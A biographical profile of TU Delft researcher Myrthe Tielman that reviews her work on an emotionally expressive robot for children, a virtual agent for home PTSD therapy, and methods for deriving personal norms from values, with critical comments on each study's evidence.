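# Myrthe Tielman: a professional biography, from therapy agents to trust between people and AI

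## Education in Utrecht and first research at TNO, 2008 to 2013

Myrthe Tielman is an assistant professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. She studies how AI systems that support people can come to understand them. According to her TU Delft staff page, *Myrthe Tielman*, this includes understanding what a person values, how much that person trusts the system, and whether the person understands the system in return. She hopes for "appropriate" trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy the other party is. She did her doctorate at TU Delft on a virtual agent for trauma therapy and joined the faculty in 2019. Before Delft, she spent five years in Utrecht on a degree that combines computer science with the study of the mind.

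### Cognitive artificial intelligence

The curriculum vitae in her doctoral thesis, *A Virtual Agent for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* (2018), lists a bachelor's degree (2008 to 2011) and a master's degree (2011 to 2013), both in Cognitive Artificial Intelligence at Utrecht University. The programme treats AI as a subject shared by several older fields. The teaching regulations for its present-day successor, Utrecht University's *Onderwijs- en examenregelingen 2024-2025* (2024), list five of them: psychology, computer science, logic, linguistics and theoretical philosophy.

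Utrecht University's *Formulier voor de invulling van het bachelorprogramma Cognitieve Kunstmatige Intelligentie* (2009), on which each student set out a course plan for approval, gives a good idea of what students had to take. It dates from October 2009, early in Tielman's second year. Eight compulsory courses made up the technical core: imperative programming, logic programming, data structures, mathematics, statistics, natural language processing, adaptive systems and logic for AI. Four more supplied the academic context: cognitive science, general logic, linguistics and a philosophy course chosen from a short list. Three of these twelve courses are about logic, and none has machine learning in its title, though the adaptive systems course may have touched on it. The 2024 regulations make a machine learning course compulsory.

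Utrecht University's *Bachelor's Programme in Computing Sciences* focuses on producing software, from specification through design and coding to documentation, and students finish by working in a group to build a product for a customer. Students of cognitive AI also learn to program, but they spend much of their remaining time on how people reason, use language and perceive.

The master's programme had rules to keep this balance. Utrecht University's *Study Plan for the Master's Programme Cognitive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) allowed no more than four courses from the computer science department, four from linguistics and four from psychology. The compulsory courses were Intelligent Agents; Logic, Language and Cognition; Methods in Perception; and Philosophy of AI. Students spent half of the second year on the master's thesis. Those who chose the research profile spent the other half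 on research too, possibly as an internship.

### Agents, user models and explicit knowledge

A few concepts from this background recur throughout Tielman's later work. One is the *virtual agent*, a computer character, usually human-like in appearance, that converses with a user. On her courses page, Tielman classes virtual agents as conversational agents, along with robots, voice assistants such as Siri and text-only chatbots. Unlike a virtual agent, a robot has a physical body, but designers of both face many of the same problems, such as when the agent should speak and how it should respond to someone's mood.

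A *support agent* is software that helps a person with daily life, health or work and adapts to that person. To adapt, it needs a *user model*, which is the information a system holds about someone, such as habits, values and context. A reminder app that works only from the clock has no user model, but it gains a small one if it stores that its user takes her pills with breakfast and sleeps late on Sundays.

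Such a system can be built in two broad ways. In *knowledge-based AI*, people write down the relevant concepts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them. In AI that learns from data, people supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Today's language models are built this second way. People can inspect written rules, so a therapist who disagrees with one can point to it and ask for a change. But someone has to write the rules, and they cover only the situations their writer foresaw. Learning copes far better with messy input such as faces and speech, but it makes it harder to work out why the system did what it did. Tielman writes on her project page that knowledge-based AI has strengths in modelling context and in transparency. It has remained one of her main tools.

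### TNO and the Aliz-e project

In 2012 and 2013 Tielman was a research intern at TNO Human Factors in Soesterberg. TNO is the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and human factors is the study of how technology fits the people who use it. Her internship was part of Aliz-e, a European project that ran from 2010 to 2014 and developed a robot to be a companion and teacher for children with diabetes.

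Children take to robots quickly, but Aliz-e needed a robot that would remain good company after the first meeting, so that it could support a child during treatment. *From theory to practice*, on the EU's project database CORDIS, describes the aim as a robot whose conversations could refer back to earlier ones and build on them, over a period of up to five days or possibly longer, with hospitalised children as the test case. The University of Plymouth coordinated the work, and DFKI's *ALIZ-E* lists TNO, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Imperial College London among the partners. According to the University of Plymouth, the teams ran dozens of studies with hundreds of children aged 7 to 11, in hospitals, summer camps and schools. In the university's account, Tony Belpaeme, the project's academic lead, said that diabetes often damages a child's confidence and argued that a robot can help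 to restore it.

Tielman's part was modelling emotional engagement in the robot so that it supports the contact with the child. She worked on this with Mark Neerincx. TNO's *Mark Neerincx* lists him as principal scientist at TNO and professor of human-centred computing at TU Delft, the two institutions that shaped her career. He studies how people and artificial agents collaborate, and in particular how they can keep learning from and adapting to each other. He continued to work on diabetes robots after Aliz-e, and in 2019 published on a robotic partner that helps children manage the disease themselves.

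The internship led to a Utrecht master's thesis, *Expressive behaviour in robot-child interaction* (2013), and to Tielman's first publication. Her co-authors were Neerincx, John-Jules Meyer of Utrecht University and Rosemarijn Looije of TNO. The paper appeared at the Conference on Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) in Bielefeld in March 2014.

### How the robot's emotions worked

In *Adaptive Emotional Expression in Robot-Child Interaction* (2014), Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues worked with the Nao, a humanoid robot 57 centimetres tall. It has 25 degrees of freedom but no movable face, so it has to express emotion through posture, gesture, voice and eye colour.

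Some psychologists divide emotion into a few basic kinds, such as happiness and sadness. Others rate each emotion on two scales, *arousal* (how exciting it is) and *valence* (how positive it is). The team chose the two scales because they let a robot pass smoothly from one mood to another and have moods with no simple name. The robot's arousal and valence each range from −1 to 1.

Two things change these values. When something emotionally relevant happens, such as the robot winning a game, each value moves halfway towards the value that the designers attached to that event:

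new value = (old value + event value) / 2

If a happy event has arousal 0.8 and valence 0.9, a robot that starts at zero on both scales moves to 0.4 and 0.45, and a second such event moves it to 0.6 and 0.675. When no event occurs, the robot's values move toward the child's own arousal and valence in the same way. This imitates emotional contagion, the tendency of people to catch each other's moods.

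With pure contagion, a sad child would make the robot sad, and the sad robot might make the child sadder. In the model, the robot therefore compensates instead of following if the child's valence or arousal drops too low, or if the arousal climbs too high.

A further setting, extroversion, comes from a personality questionnaire that the child fills in beforehand. The robot adopts the child's score as its own, because earlier research had found that people tend to like robots whose personality resembles theirs. This single number is about as small as a user model can get. The settings then drive the robot's behaviour:

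- Higher arousal makes the voice louder, higher and faster. Red eyes go with high arousal and blue eyes with low arousal.
- Higher valence raises the trunk, and valence and arousal together raise the head.
- Extroversion adds to the volume of the voice and, together with arousal, to the size of the gestures.
- Whole-body poses accompany events only. The happy pose has both arms in the air, which would make it very hard to go on playing a game.

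The team wrote the model in GOAL, a programming language for agents that builds on the logic language Prolog. A GOAL program keeps fixed facts apart from beliefs that can change. The team stored the links between mood and behaviour as fixed facts and the robot's current mood as a belief, and rules determined what to adapt and when. The team took the links from published research on how people express emotion and wrote them in by hand. They trained no part of the model on data, which makes the robot a clear case of knowledge-based AI.

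### The quiz experiment

Tielman and colleagues tested whether the emotion model made a difference to children at a primary school in Barneveld. The nine girls and nine boys who took part had a mean age of just under nine. Each child played a quiz against two Nao robots in turn. One, the "affective" robot, ran the emotion model. The other made only small random movements unrelated to emotion, such as swaying its hips. The robots looked identical, so they wore different shirts and went by the names Charlie and Robin. Half of the children met the affective robot first and half met it second.

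The child and the robot sat facing each other with a tablet on a seesaw between them. They took turns asking each other multiple-choice questions about trivia and health, twelve in all. The robot had a 75% chance of answering a question correctly. Each game lasted about ten minutes, with a short chat before and after.

The robot could not read a child's face, so an experimenter sat in the same room, watched the child, marked the child's arousal and valence on a grid on a laptop, and picked the robot's next line from a script. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz set-up. The experiment therefore tested the rules for expressing emotion but not the robot's ability to recognise it, which is arguably the harder half of the problem.

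The team expected trouble with questionnaires, because children tend to give every robot top marks. They tried to take the edge off the novelty with an introductory lesson beforehand, and they also filmed the games and counted what the children did. One score measured how expressive a child was, with stronger signs such as laughter counting double. The other measured how positive the expressions were:

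valence = smiles + 2 × (laughter + excited bouncing + positive exclamations) − (startles + negative exclamations) − 2 × (shrugs and sighs)

This analysis covered 17 children because of a camera problem. Expressiveness averaged 33.6 with the affective robot and 29.1 with the other. The valence score averaged 29.2 with the affective robot and 24.9 with the other. Both differences were statistically significant in one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Both would also be significant in the stricter two-tailed test, though the expressiveness result only narrowly.

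These differences are modest, and the group was small and varied a great deal. The scoring also has a weakness, because the experimenter who did it from the videos almost certainly knew which robot was which. A second experimenter rescored two of the children and counted fewer smiles (24 and 11, compared with the first's 30 and 14), but in much the same proportion. This gives some support for the direction of the effect, but less for its exact size.

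The questionnaires, which asked the children directly about fun, showed no significant difference between the robots on any measure, whether the children rated each robot separately or had to choose between the two. Both robots scored very high, as the team had feared. These results make it hard to accept fully what Tielman and colleagues infer from the extra smiles and laughter, that children *enjoy* an emotionally expressive robot more. It is safer to conclude that an expressive robot makes children more expressive. People return each other's expressions more or less automatically, as the team notes in the paper, and a robot that throws its arms in the air gives a child more to react to.

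When explaining their choices, thirteen children mentioned that a robot showed emotion, and ten of them preferred the affective robot in the end. One girl said, "She showed her feelings and because of this I felt a stronger friendship." Nine children chose a robot because it was easier to understand, and eight of them preferred the robot without emotions. The affective robot was probably harder to understand because the pitch of its voice rose and fell with its arousal. Another master's student had used the same voice adaptations but kept them constant during the conversation, and had found no loss of intelligibility. Movement therefore seemed a better way for this robot to express emotion than a fluctuating voice.

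Trust, which later became Tielman's main subject, already appears here in questions put to eight- and nine-year-olds. The affective robot scored higher on empathy and emotion, while the calmer one scored higher on acceptance and trust, and some children said they found the calmer robot more trustworthy. According to the paper, this gives "some reason to believe" that showing emotion raises empathy and lowers trust. The evidence is at most a hint, because each topic had only one forced-choice question and no difference was significant. If the effect is real, it would be awkward for designers of companion robots, because the behaviour that wins a child's affection might also reduce the child's trust.

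The affective robot showed emotions and adapted them to the child, while the other robot did neither. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore could not separate the effects of these two features. That would have required a third robot that showed emotions without regard to how the child felt. TU Delft's research portal lists 110 Scopus citations for the study.

Tielman had already moved to Delft by the time of the conference in Bielefeld. Neerincx had a part in the move as well. In her thesis acknowledgements, Tielman thanks "Mark" for thinking of her when the doctoral project was starting, and Neerincx became her *promotor*, the professor who formally supervises a Dutch doctorate.

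## Doctoral work at TU Delft on a virtual agent for trauma therapy, 2013 to 2018

Tielman held a PhD post in TU Delft's Interactive Intelligence group from 2013 to 2017. Willem-Paul Brinkman was her *copromotor*, or second supervisor, alongside Neerincx. She studied how a virtual agent could help people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) through a therapy that many of them find very hard to face. Like the robot in Aliz-e, the agent worked from knowledge that people had written down for it, but this time much of it came from therapists.

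### A therapy that patients avoid

PTSD can develop after exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Its symptoms include flashbacks, nightmares, constant alertness and avoidance of reminders of the event. Tielman cites an estimate that 7.4% of people in the Netherlands have it at some point in their lives.

Effective treatments exist, but they require patients to face what they avoid. In *exposure*, a patient goes back to the traumatic memory repeatedly and in detail until the automatic fear response weakens. Many patients deliberately push the memory away, and often they also cannot recall parts of it. Symptoms may get worse before they get better, and many people drop out.

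Others never start treatment. It costs money, the nearest therapist may be far away, and people worry about what their family or employer would think. According to World Health Organization figures that Tielman cites, 35% to 50% of people with a severe mental disorder in high-income countries receive no treatment. Therapy on a home computer could remove some of these barriers. Tielman worked on what she calls an *autonomous e-mental health system*, an application that people can use at least partly without a human caregiver.

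Her research was part of VESP ("Virtual eCoaching and storytelling technology for post-traumatic stress disorder treatment"), a project funded by the Dutch research council NWO. According to a January 2018 TU Delft press release, Delft built the technology and Erasmus University Rotterdam was to test it clinically. The clinical partners were GGZ Delfland, Lucertis, Centrum'45 and the Ambulatorium in Rotterdam.

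Tielman first showed ten experts in trauma treatment scenarios of how a virtual coach might behave, along with strong claims meant to provoke discussion. She drew ten guidelines from their responses. Among other things, the coach should never act shocked or disappointed, and it should keep its compliments factual, saying that the patient has completed a task rather than that the patient is wonderful. It should take patients seriously, but it should help them set a date for starting exposure rather than leave the decision to them alone, because they might put it off.

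### How the therapy system works

The result was 3MR_2, the second version of a system called Multi-Modal Memory Restructuring. Patients used the first version mainly in a clinic, together with a therapist. The second offers twelve sessions at home, in one edition for war veterans and another for adults who suffered sexual abuse as children. The first two sessions familiarise the patient with the system, starting with a positive memory. The next eight deal with three traumatic memories of increasing impact, and the last two are for review and preventing relapse. A session on a traumatic memory goes roughly like this:

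1. The patient fills in questionnaires about PTSD symptoms and depression, reads an introduction and picks the feeling that is strongest at that moment.
2. The patient opens a page of a digital diary, and the agent asks questions about the memory. The patient answers in writing and can add photos, music, maps and words for emotions. If an item is too painful to look at, the patient can darken it.
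3. The patient rebuilds the scene in a 3D world, using ready-made models of furniture, vehicles and people. In a later session, the patient makes several scenes that tell the story in order, and can view them through the eyes of anyone present.
4. The agent asks about the finished world. If a figure is lying down, or the patient has added an explosion, it asks what this event meant to the patient.
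5. The patient again picks the strongest feeling, which makes any change visible.

Most virtual reality therapy for PTSD puts the patient in a world built by someone else. This can work for soldiers who served in similar places, but few other patients have memories set in such similar surroundings. In 3MR_2, patients build the world themselves, which requires them to actively recall the memory.

The agent speaks with a computer-generated voice but cannot understand what anyone says or types. It reacts only to clicks and to certain events in the 3D world. A therapist could in principle have read its whole script beforehand, which is not possible with today's language-model chatbots.

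A human therapist uses graphs to follow the patient's questionnaire scores, distress ratings and activity, and decides whether to step in, for instance when the depression score rises steeply or the patient stops doing sessions. The patient can also send the therapist a secure message.

### Written or spoken explanations

Therapists usually explain to patients how a treatment works and why they must do its unpleasant parts, which is called *psychoeducation*. A virtual agent can speak the explanation or show it as text, and Tielman saw reasons for both. People tend to remember text better, but an agent that speaks may seem more expert and earn more trust.

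Tielman compared spoken and written explanations with 46 university staff and students. Giving patients only part of a treatment would have been unethical, so the participants did expressive writing, an exercise in which healthy people write about bad experiences. Each first listed five very negative memories and rated how stressful they were. One group then heard the agent explain the exercise, and the other read the explanation on the screen. The agent advised everyone to choose their worst memory, and they spent 15 minutes writing about the one they chose. She had promised that nobody would read the texts, so she counted words, emotion labels and other diary items and combined the counts into an index with an average of zero.

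The two groups chose about equally stressful memories. Those who had read the explanation wrote a little more thoroughly (0.11 on the index, against −0.11), but the difference could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Tielman adjusted for how positive people were about the agent and how well they remembered the explanation, and even then barely (p = 0.047).

The adjustment favours text because the listeners were slightly more positive about the agent, and people who were more positive wrote more. But if speech makes people like an agent more, a designer would want to count that as an effect of speech. Tielman's advice to present psychoeducation as text therefore rests on weak evidence. It is clearer in the data that people were divided on whether the agent was useful, with few in the middle.

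### Questions that follow the memory

To ask good questions about a memory, the agent needs information about what such a memory may contain. Tielman gave it an *ontology*, a structured description of the concepts in a domain and how they relate, which a program can reason with. Her ontology of trauma covers locations, objects, people, actions, senses and emotions. Each divides into narrower classes, and each class has properties the agent can ask about.

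Suppose a veteran is describing an attack. The agent asks where it happened and offers a list of places. If none fits, the veteran can click "other", and the agent asks again with broader categories. Suppose the veteran clicks "road". In the ontology, a road has a destination, so the agent asks where the road goes and whether the veteran was there often, and the veteran types the answers into the diary. In the next session, the agent asks what people were doing. If the veteran picks "shooting", it asks what the target was and what happened just before and after.

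Tielman tested the principle on holiday memories. Twenty-four staff and students each described two holidays, one with questions from an ontology and one with a fixed list of questions on the same topics. The fixed list had to cover every case, so one question asked people to think of the surroundings and the weather if they had been outside, and of the type of place if they had been inside. This was another Wizard of Oz set-up, in which an experimenter operated both systems from a script.

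In the same amount of time, people wrote more with the fixed list than with the ontology (285 words against 237) and covered more topics (ten against eight). To compare the level of detail, Tielman looked only at topics that a person had covered with both systems. On those topics, people used an average of 22 descriptive words, mostly adjectives, with the ontology and 16 with the list. The numbers of objects, people, feelings and references to time did not differ significantly, and the participants did not prefer either system.

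Tielman concludes that people recall memories in more detail with the ontology. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the ontology system prompted people to say more when they answered a request for a description in fewer than six words, and the fixed list had no such rule. Some of the extra adjectives may come from this prompting, which a designer could add to any list of questions.

### Encouragement when symptoms get worse

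The agent also has to motivate patients to continue therapy. Tielman, Neerincx and Brinkman explain in *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Motivational Messages by a Virtual Agent* (2019), the published version of this part of the thesis, that there was little data from which a program could learn what to say because conversations between therapists and patients are private. The team therefore asked therapists to write the messages.

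Thirteen therapists from six clinics each saw nine situations twice. The situations combined falling, stable or rising symptoms with high, medium or low patient trust in a good outcome. The therapists wrote what they would say, which gave 234 answers. Tielman and colleagues split these into 844 statements, sorted them into types such as compliments and empathy, and calculated how likely each type was in each situation.

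To build a message, the program takes every type with a probability above 0.5. It then adds other types according to their probability until it has three or four statements, which is about as many as the therapists used. For a patient with rising symptoms and low trust, three types pass the threshold: noting the change in symptoms, giving perspective and motivating. The therapists averaged four statements in this situation, so the program adds a fourth, in this case empathy. It then picks a sentence of each type at random:

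- **Noting the change:** the agent has seen that the complaints have become substantially worse.
- **Empathy:** "I'm sorry to hear that."
- **Perspective:** it is always hard work before any results show.
- **Motivation:** "Hold on!"

To test the messages, the team recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The analysis included 207 of the 529 people who started. Most of the others had not finished or could not confirm that they had read everything. The participants imagined themselves in each of the nine situations and watched a video clip of the agent. One group heard messages fitted to the situation, and another heard general encouragement. In the third group's clips, the agent only acknowledged the completed questionnaires, usually with thanks, and sometimes then moved on with the session.

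Both kinds of encouragement raised motivation and trust in the therapy more than the neutral messages did. This was an easy test to pass, because someone whose symptoms are getting worse may well find a bare "thank you" discouraging. Comparing fitted messages with general ones is more informative. People felt more heard by the agent when the message fitted their situation, and when symptoms were rising, fitted messages also raised motivation and trust more than general ones did.

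The general messages motivated people more in one situation, when symptoms were falling but the patient had little trust. Tielman suggests that the fitted messages told patients about their improvement, while most of the general ones reassured them that therapy is hard for everyone. Someone who doubts the therapy may need that reassurance more.

### Detecting risk and calling in a human

People with PTSD have a higher risk of suicide, so a system they use alone at home has to deal with that. Tielman interviewed eight experts and studied existing safety protocols. She then drew up three models that designers can adapt to their own applications.

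The first is for detecting risk. A system looks for signs of a possible problem by scanning what the user types for certain words or by asking specific questions, then assesses how serious the problem is. If a suitable questionnaire exists, clinicians can set a score above which the system refers the user to a human. If not, the system checks whether the problem is severe, long-lasting and getting worse. By default, it refers the user if at least two of these are true.

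The second model covers automatic referral, which requires the user's consent beforehand. If a caregiver can take over the conversation at once, the system tells the user and hands it over. Otherwise, in a crisis, it alerts the caregiver and tells the user when to expect contact. It also gives the user contact details and suggests ways to reduce the danger in the meantime. If there is no crisis, it asks the user to contact the caregiver and informs the caregiver, who gets in touch if the user does not do so in time.

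Automatic referral is impossible when users are anonymous, as many prefer to be. In the third model, the system therefore encourages users to seek help themselves, and chooses its approach based on how serious the problem is and how they feel about seeing a professional. It gives contact details to those who are willing and tries to persuade those who are in doubt. If someone refuses and the problem is not severe, it accepts the refusal, on the theory that pressure would only make them more resistant.

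Tielman tested this third model online with 160 people, who imagined having sleeping problems and chatted with an agent. She asked each person beforehand whether money, travel time or stigma would be most likely to keep them from a therapist, and built the answer into the scenario. Someone who had named 50 dollars as a problem might read that the only possible clinic would cost at least that much.

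Persuasion made doubtful people more likely to say they would seek care, and willing people said they would after just receiving the contact details. But people set against seeing a therapist felt more heard when the agent tried to persuade them than when it accepted their refusal, and they were no more likely to come back to an agent that had accepted it. Tielman thinks the imagined objections may have been too weak, because an agent can answer a worry about money more easily than a belief that nothing is wrong. That is plausible, but the study still doesn't support accepting a refusal, the gentlest of the three approaches. She did not test the other two models.

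### Former patients and the missing clinical test

Tielman tried out the whole system with only four former patients, two male veterans and two women who had experienced childhood sexual abuse. They went through the first session, then parts of two later ones while thinking of a traumatic memory of their own. They answered the multiple-choice questions about that memory but only rated the open ones. On a scale from −50 (works against recalling the memory) to 50 (helps a lot), the questions scored 15 on average. Tielman revised the low-scoring ones.

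One of the veterans thought the agent would get in the way of therapy. He had used an earlier system without one, which may have made him impatient with the agent. Opinions were also divided in the experiment on psychoeducation. Patients who share his view cannot follow the therapy in 3MR_2 without the agent.

None of the experiments took place with patients during treatment. Tielman measured motivation, adherence and similar factors because other research links them to the success of therapy, and she tested each of the agent's skills separately. Some participants in the online studies had relevant experience. For instance, almost a third of those who judged the motivational messages showed signs of PTSD, and their overall answers did not differ measurably from the rest. However, participants only imagined that their symptoms were getting worse, which is very different from experiencing it.

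The thesis therefore does not establish whether 3MR_2 reduces PTSD symptoms. The Erasmus team was responsible for that question, and the consortium was still looking for participants when Tielman defended her thesis.

### The defence and the press

During her doctorate, Tielman spent time in Edinburgh in 2015 and at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2016. The agent in the sleep study ran on software from USC's Institute for Creative Technologies. Albert Rizzo of that institute sat on her doctoral committee. He had worked on SimCoach, a virtual character that guides veterans who may have PTSD towards help. The committee also included Catholijn Jonker and Frances Brazier of TU Delft and Panos Markopoulos of Eindhoven University of Technology.

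Tielman defended her thesis on 25 January 2018. Her PhD post had ended the year before, and she was already working as a postdoctoral researcher in the same group. Such a gap is common in the Netherlands, where candidates usually defend their thesis in public some months after they finish writing it.

In TU Delft's press release for the occasion, she said the system could reduce the cost of mental healthcare and help people who live far from a clinic or would rather keep their experiences private. She also explained that patients have only a limited say in what their coach looks like because the system sometimes decides, for example to keep the coach from resembling the perpetrator of the abuse.

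## Postdoctoral work on values and norms from 2017, and its continuation

The therapy agent adapted its questions to a patient's memory and its encouragement to the patient's symptoms. As a postdoctoral researcher in the Interactive Intelligence group from 2017 to 2019, Tielman turned to what people find important in life. According to TU Delft, she studied how to represent human norms and values formally, to create more trustworthy personal agents.

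The post was part of CoreSAEP, short for Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners. "Electronic partner" was the project's term for a support agent. NWO funded the project through a Vidi, a personal grant of 800,000 euros to Birna van Riemsdijk, then an assistant professor in the group. According to the University of Twente's *Computational Reasoning for Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, she won the grant in 2014, but the project started in 2017 and was due to run until December 2022. The project aimed to develop software that adapts to how people live. The job advertisement, Logic List Mailing Archive's *PhD student position and postdoctoral position in socially adaptive computing*, offered a two-year postdoctoral position and asked for expertise in formal methods or knowledge representation, preferably with some affinity with the ethics of information technology.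 Its examples of what such software might decide for someone were which data to share with whom and whom to contact when help is needed.

Catholijn Jonker, a professor at Delft and Leiden who also sat on Tielman's doctoral committee, was the third member of the team behind the papers on norms. Jonker's *Research Projects & Programmes* lists work on negotiation and on what people and artificial agents should know about each other to work well together. Jonker also co-founded the Delft Design for Values institute in 2017, and Tielman later joined its management team. TU Delft's *People*, the staff page for CoreSAEP, describes Jonker's part in the project as the modelling of values and daily behaviour by laypeople, and Tielman's as how to use knowledge of a person's behaviour and values to offer useful and appropriate support.

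### Values, norms and context

Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018), in *What should I do?*, define a *value* as something that a person or group considers important in life, such as health or safety. Values are general and change little over time, which makes them useful for explaining why people act as they do. But a support agent can't decide what to do at a particular moment from values alone. It also needs *norms*, which are rules about what someone should, may or should not do in a given situation.

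Norms in multi-agent systems usually regulate how the agents treat each other. The norms in these papers are more personal, and Tielman and colleagues compare them to a person's preferences about their own behaviour. An example would be "Do not take sunglasses when you are late."

*Context* is any circumstance that the description of the action leaves out, such as the weather, time, place or company. It matters because it can change how an action relates to one value but not another. For example, cycling is good for health and sustainability, but in snow it is less healthy and still just as sustainable.

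Tielman and colleagues had the program derive norms from a user's values, whereas other researchers had used values to explain where existing norms come from. If the user's values or circumstances change, the program can then update the norms by itself.

### How the program derives a norm

The starting point is a small tree, with an activity at the top and its parts below. Each part has a number for every value it affects, positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. A *contextual factor* adjusts one of these numbers. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨s, a, v, w⟩, meaning that situation s changes the effect of action a on value v by the amount w.

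In the paper's example, John has back problems, and his agent encourages him to leave his umbrella at home. One day he gets caught in the rain and catches a cold. Taking an umbrella has a value of −1 for John's health because of its weight. The factor ⟨rain, taking umbrella, health, +3⟩ raises this to 2 when it rains, so the agent should now advise him to take it.

A norm is a tuple too: ⟨deoc, e, ac, a, C⟩. The first element is the type of norm (obligation, permission or prohibition), e is the person, ac the larger activity, a the action, and C the set of situations in which the norm holds. The program derives the norms in this order:

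1. It makes every necessary part of the activity an obligation, whatever the user's values.
2. For each optional part, it adds up the effects on all values without any context. A positive sum gives an obligation, zero a permission and a negative sum a prohibition.
3. It repeats the sum for each situation separately, and adds a norm only if the result differs in type from the general one.
4. It does the same for pairs of situations, then for threes, and so on, each time comparing the result with the less specific norms.

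The paper's main example is getting ready to drive. Finding the car keys is necessary, so it becomes an obligation at once. Taking sunglasses is optional and affects two values, punctuality and safety. Suppose, with numbers chosen here only for illustration, that it costs 1 point of punctuality and gains 1 point of safety, that bright sun adds 3 and that running late subtracts 2:

| Situation | Sum | Norm |
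|---|---|---|
| No context | −1 + 1 = 0 | You may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | 0 + 3 = 3 | Take sunglasses |
| Running late | 0 − 2 = −2 | Do not take sunglasses |
| Bright sun and running late | 0 + 3 − 2 = 1 | Take sunglasses |

When several norms apply, the agent follows the most specific one, a principle that lawyers call *lex specialis*. The last row is necessary because the second and third norms contradict each other on a bright morning when the driver is late, and neither is more specific. Without a norm for that combination, the agent could not choose between them.

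*Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) extended the method to choices between different ways of doing the same thing. For example, someone can go to the doctor by route A or route B, but not by both. The program therefore makes the option with the highest sum an obligation and prohibits the others. If several options tie for the highest sum, it permits each of them. Route A might score 2 for safety by day, and the context "late at night" might change this by −5, to −3. If route B scored 1 at all hours, the user should take A by day and B at night.

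The method is easy to inspect, which suits an agent that people are supposed to trust, though neither paper includes a test with users. It also loses a good deal of information, because a sum of 0.1 gives an obligation just as a sum of 10 does. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge this problem with an example. Someone who takes sunglasses when late may lose a minute, while someone who forgets the car keys will not arrive at all, yet both norms look equally binding.

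Adding up numbers also assumes that values are commensurable, or measurable on a common scale, so that enough safety makes up for any loss of punctuality. It also treats situations as independent, but for a cyclist, rain and darkness together may be much more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks. The authors state both assumptions and call neither trivial. They also leave out how important each value is to the individual, which is odd for a personal agent, and suggest weights for values as one of the first additions.

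### What the user has to tell the agent

The program derives the norms without further input, but someone must first supply the parts of each activity, which parts are necessary, alternative ways of doing the activity, the values at stake, and a number for every effect and every relevant situation. Tielman and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask users about their habits. It seems doubtful, though, that many people could give such exact numbers, for example whether rain changes the effect of an umbrella on their health by 3 or by 4.

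Even naming the value is hard, because people have often never thought about their values explicitly and may not fully understand the concept, as Moonen and Tielman (2020) note in *Linking actions to value categories*. They tried to make this easier by offering only values that fit the action. For each of 40 everyday actions, seven researchers at Delft picked the three most likely of ten broad value categories. The shortlist for exercise was achievement, security and self-direction.

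Moonen and Tielman then asked people on Mechanical Turk which value would most likely underlie each of 19 actions. Half chose from the full list and half from the shortlist. Among the 135 people in the analysis, those with the shortlist answered faster and found the task easier, and they did not feel significantly more often that an answer was missing. This last result may not show that the shortlist is sufficient, because people may not miss an option they haven't seen. The answers also give only the name of a value, but deriving norms requires a number.

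In 2017 Michael Winikoff and colleagues published a different approach to values, in which an agent uses them to choose between plans without norms in between. Once the agent has satisfied a value up to its threshold, that value temporarily counts for less. Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk mention this as a possible way to add priorities to their own framework. Winikoff has also written a paper with Tielman and van Riemsdijk. Tielman lists a research visit to Victoria University of Wellington, New Zealand, in October and November 2019.

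### Asking why someone did not keep to a plan

What a user tells an agent at the start will go out of date. Pei-Yu Chen studied this problem in a doctorate at Delft, with Jonker and Dirk Heylen of the University of Twente as promotors and Tielman and van Riemsdijk as copromotors. The dissertation is titled *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026). An *alignment dialogue* is a conversation in which a user and an agent try to bring the agent's support back into line with what the user wants.

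Suppose Anna has told her agent that she wants to eat less sugar, and the agent adjusts her online groceries. Then she puts sweets in her basket. She may have given in to temptation, or it may be her birthday. If it is her birthday, the advice was wrong, and the agent should add birthdays to its user model as a context in which sweets are fine. The agent can ask her which it is, but a question about a lapse can easily sound like a reproach.

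Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, compared three ways of asking, with 234 people whom they recruited online. Each participant told a chatbot about one health goal and three situations that might make it difficult to keep to it. The chatbot picked one of these situations at random and asked about it in one of three ways:

- **Exploratory:** four open questions, which begin with what influenced the choice and then keep asking why. The team took the idea from laddering interviews, which lead people step by step from a concrete detail to the value behind it.
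- **Focused:** three open questions, about the social side of the situation, its context, and the person's values.
- **Structured choice:** the same three questions, with lists of answers to choose from.

At the end, the chatbot summarized people's reasons, and they rated how accurate and complete the summary was. Chen and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions may limit the depth of the answers, so that people find the summary less complete. Open questions brought out more detail, but they take more time and effort and may make the conversation less pleasant.

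The team had also expected the repeated "why" to provoke more shame and guilt, but it did not measurably do so. How much shame and guilt people felt depended on how prone to shame they were in general, not on the type of question. People in the exploratory group did feel less pride in their own efforts than those in the focused group. However, the study covered only lapses that people anticipated, and it may well hurt more when an agent asks about a gym session someone skipped an hour ago.

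In the open answers, people talked about personal difficulties, priorities and tangible results as well as values. The 2018 framework contains only actions, values and contexts, so it has no obvious place for some of this. The researchers also sorted the open answers by hand, but a working agent would have to sort them itself before it could update anything. Multiple-choice answers make that step easy, which may be their main advantage.

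### A simulated child with values

In the most recent study in this line, *Training Child Helpline Counselors with Value-Integrated Chat Simulations*, Mohammed Al Owayyed, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) gave values to the agent, a simulated child that helpline trainees practise talking to. Volunteers at children's helplines learn partly through role-play, which takes a lot of experienced people's time. The Dutch helpline trained more than 340 new volunteers in 2023. Al Owayyed, Brinkman, Tielman and others had earlier built Lilobot, a chatbot that plays a bullied child for trainees to practise on.

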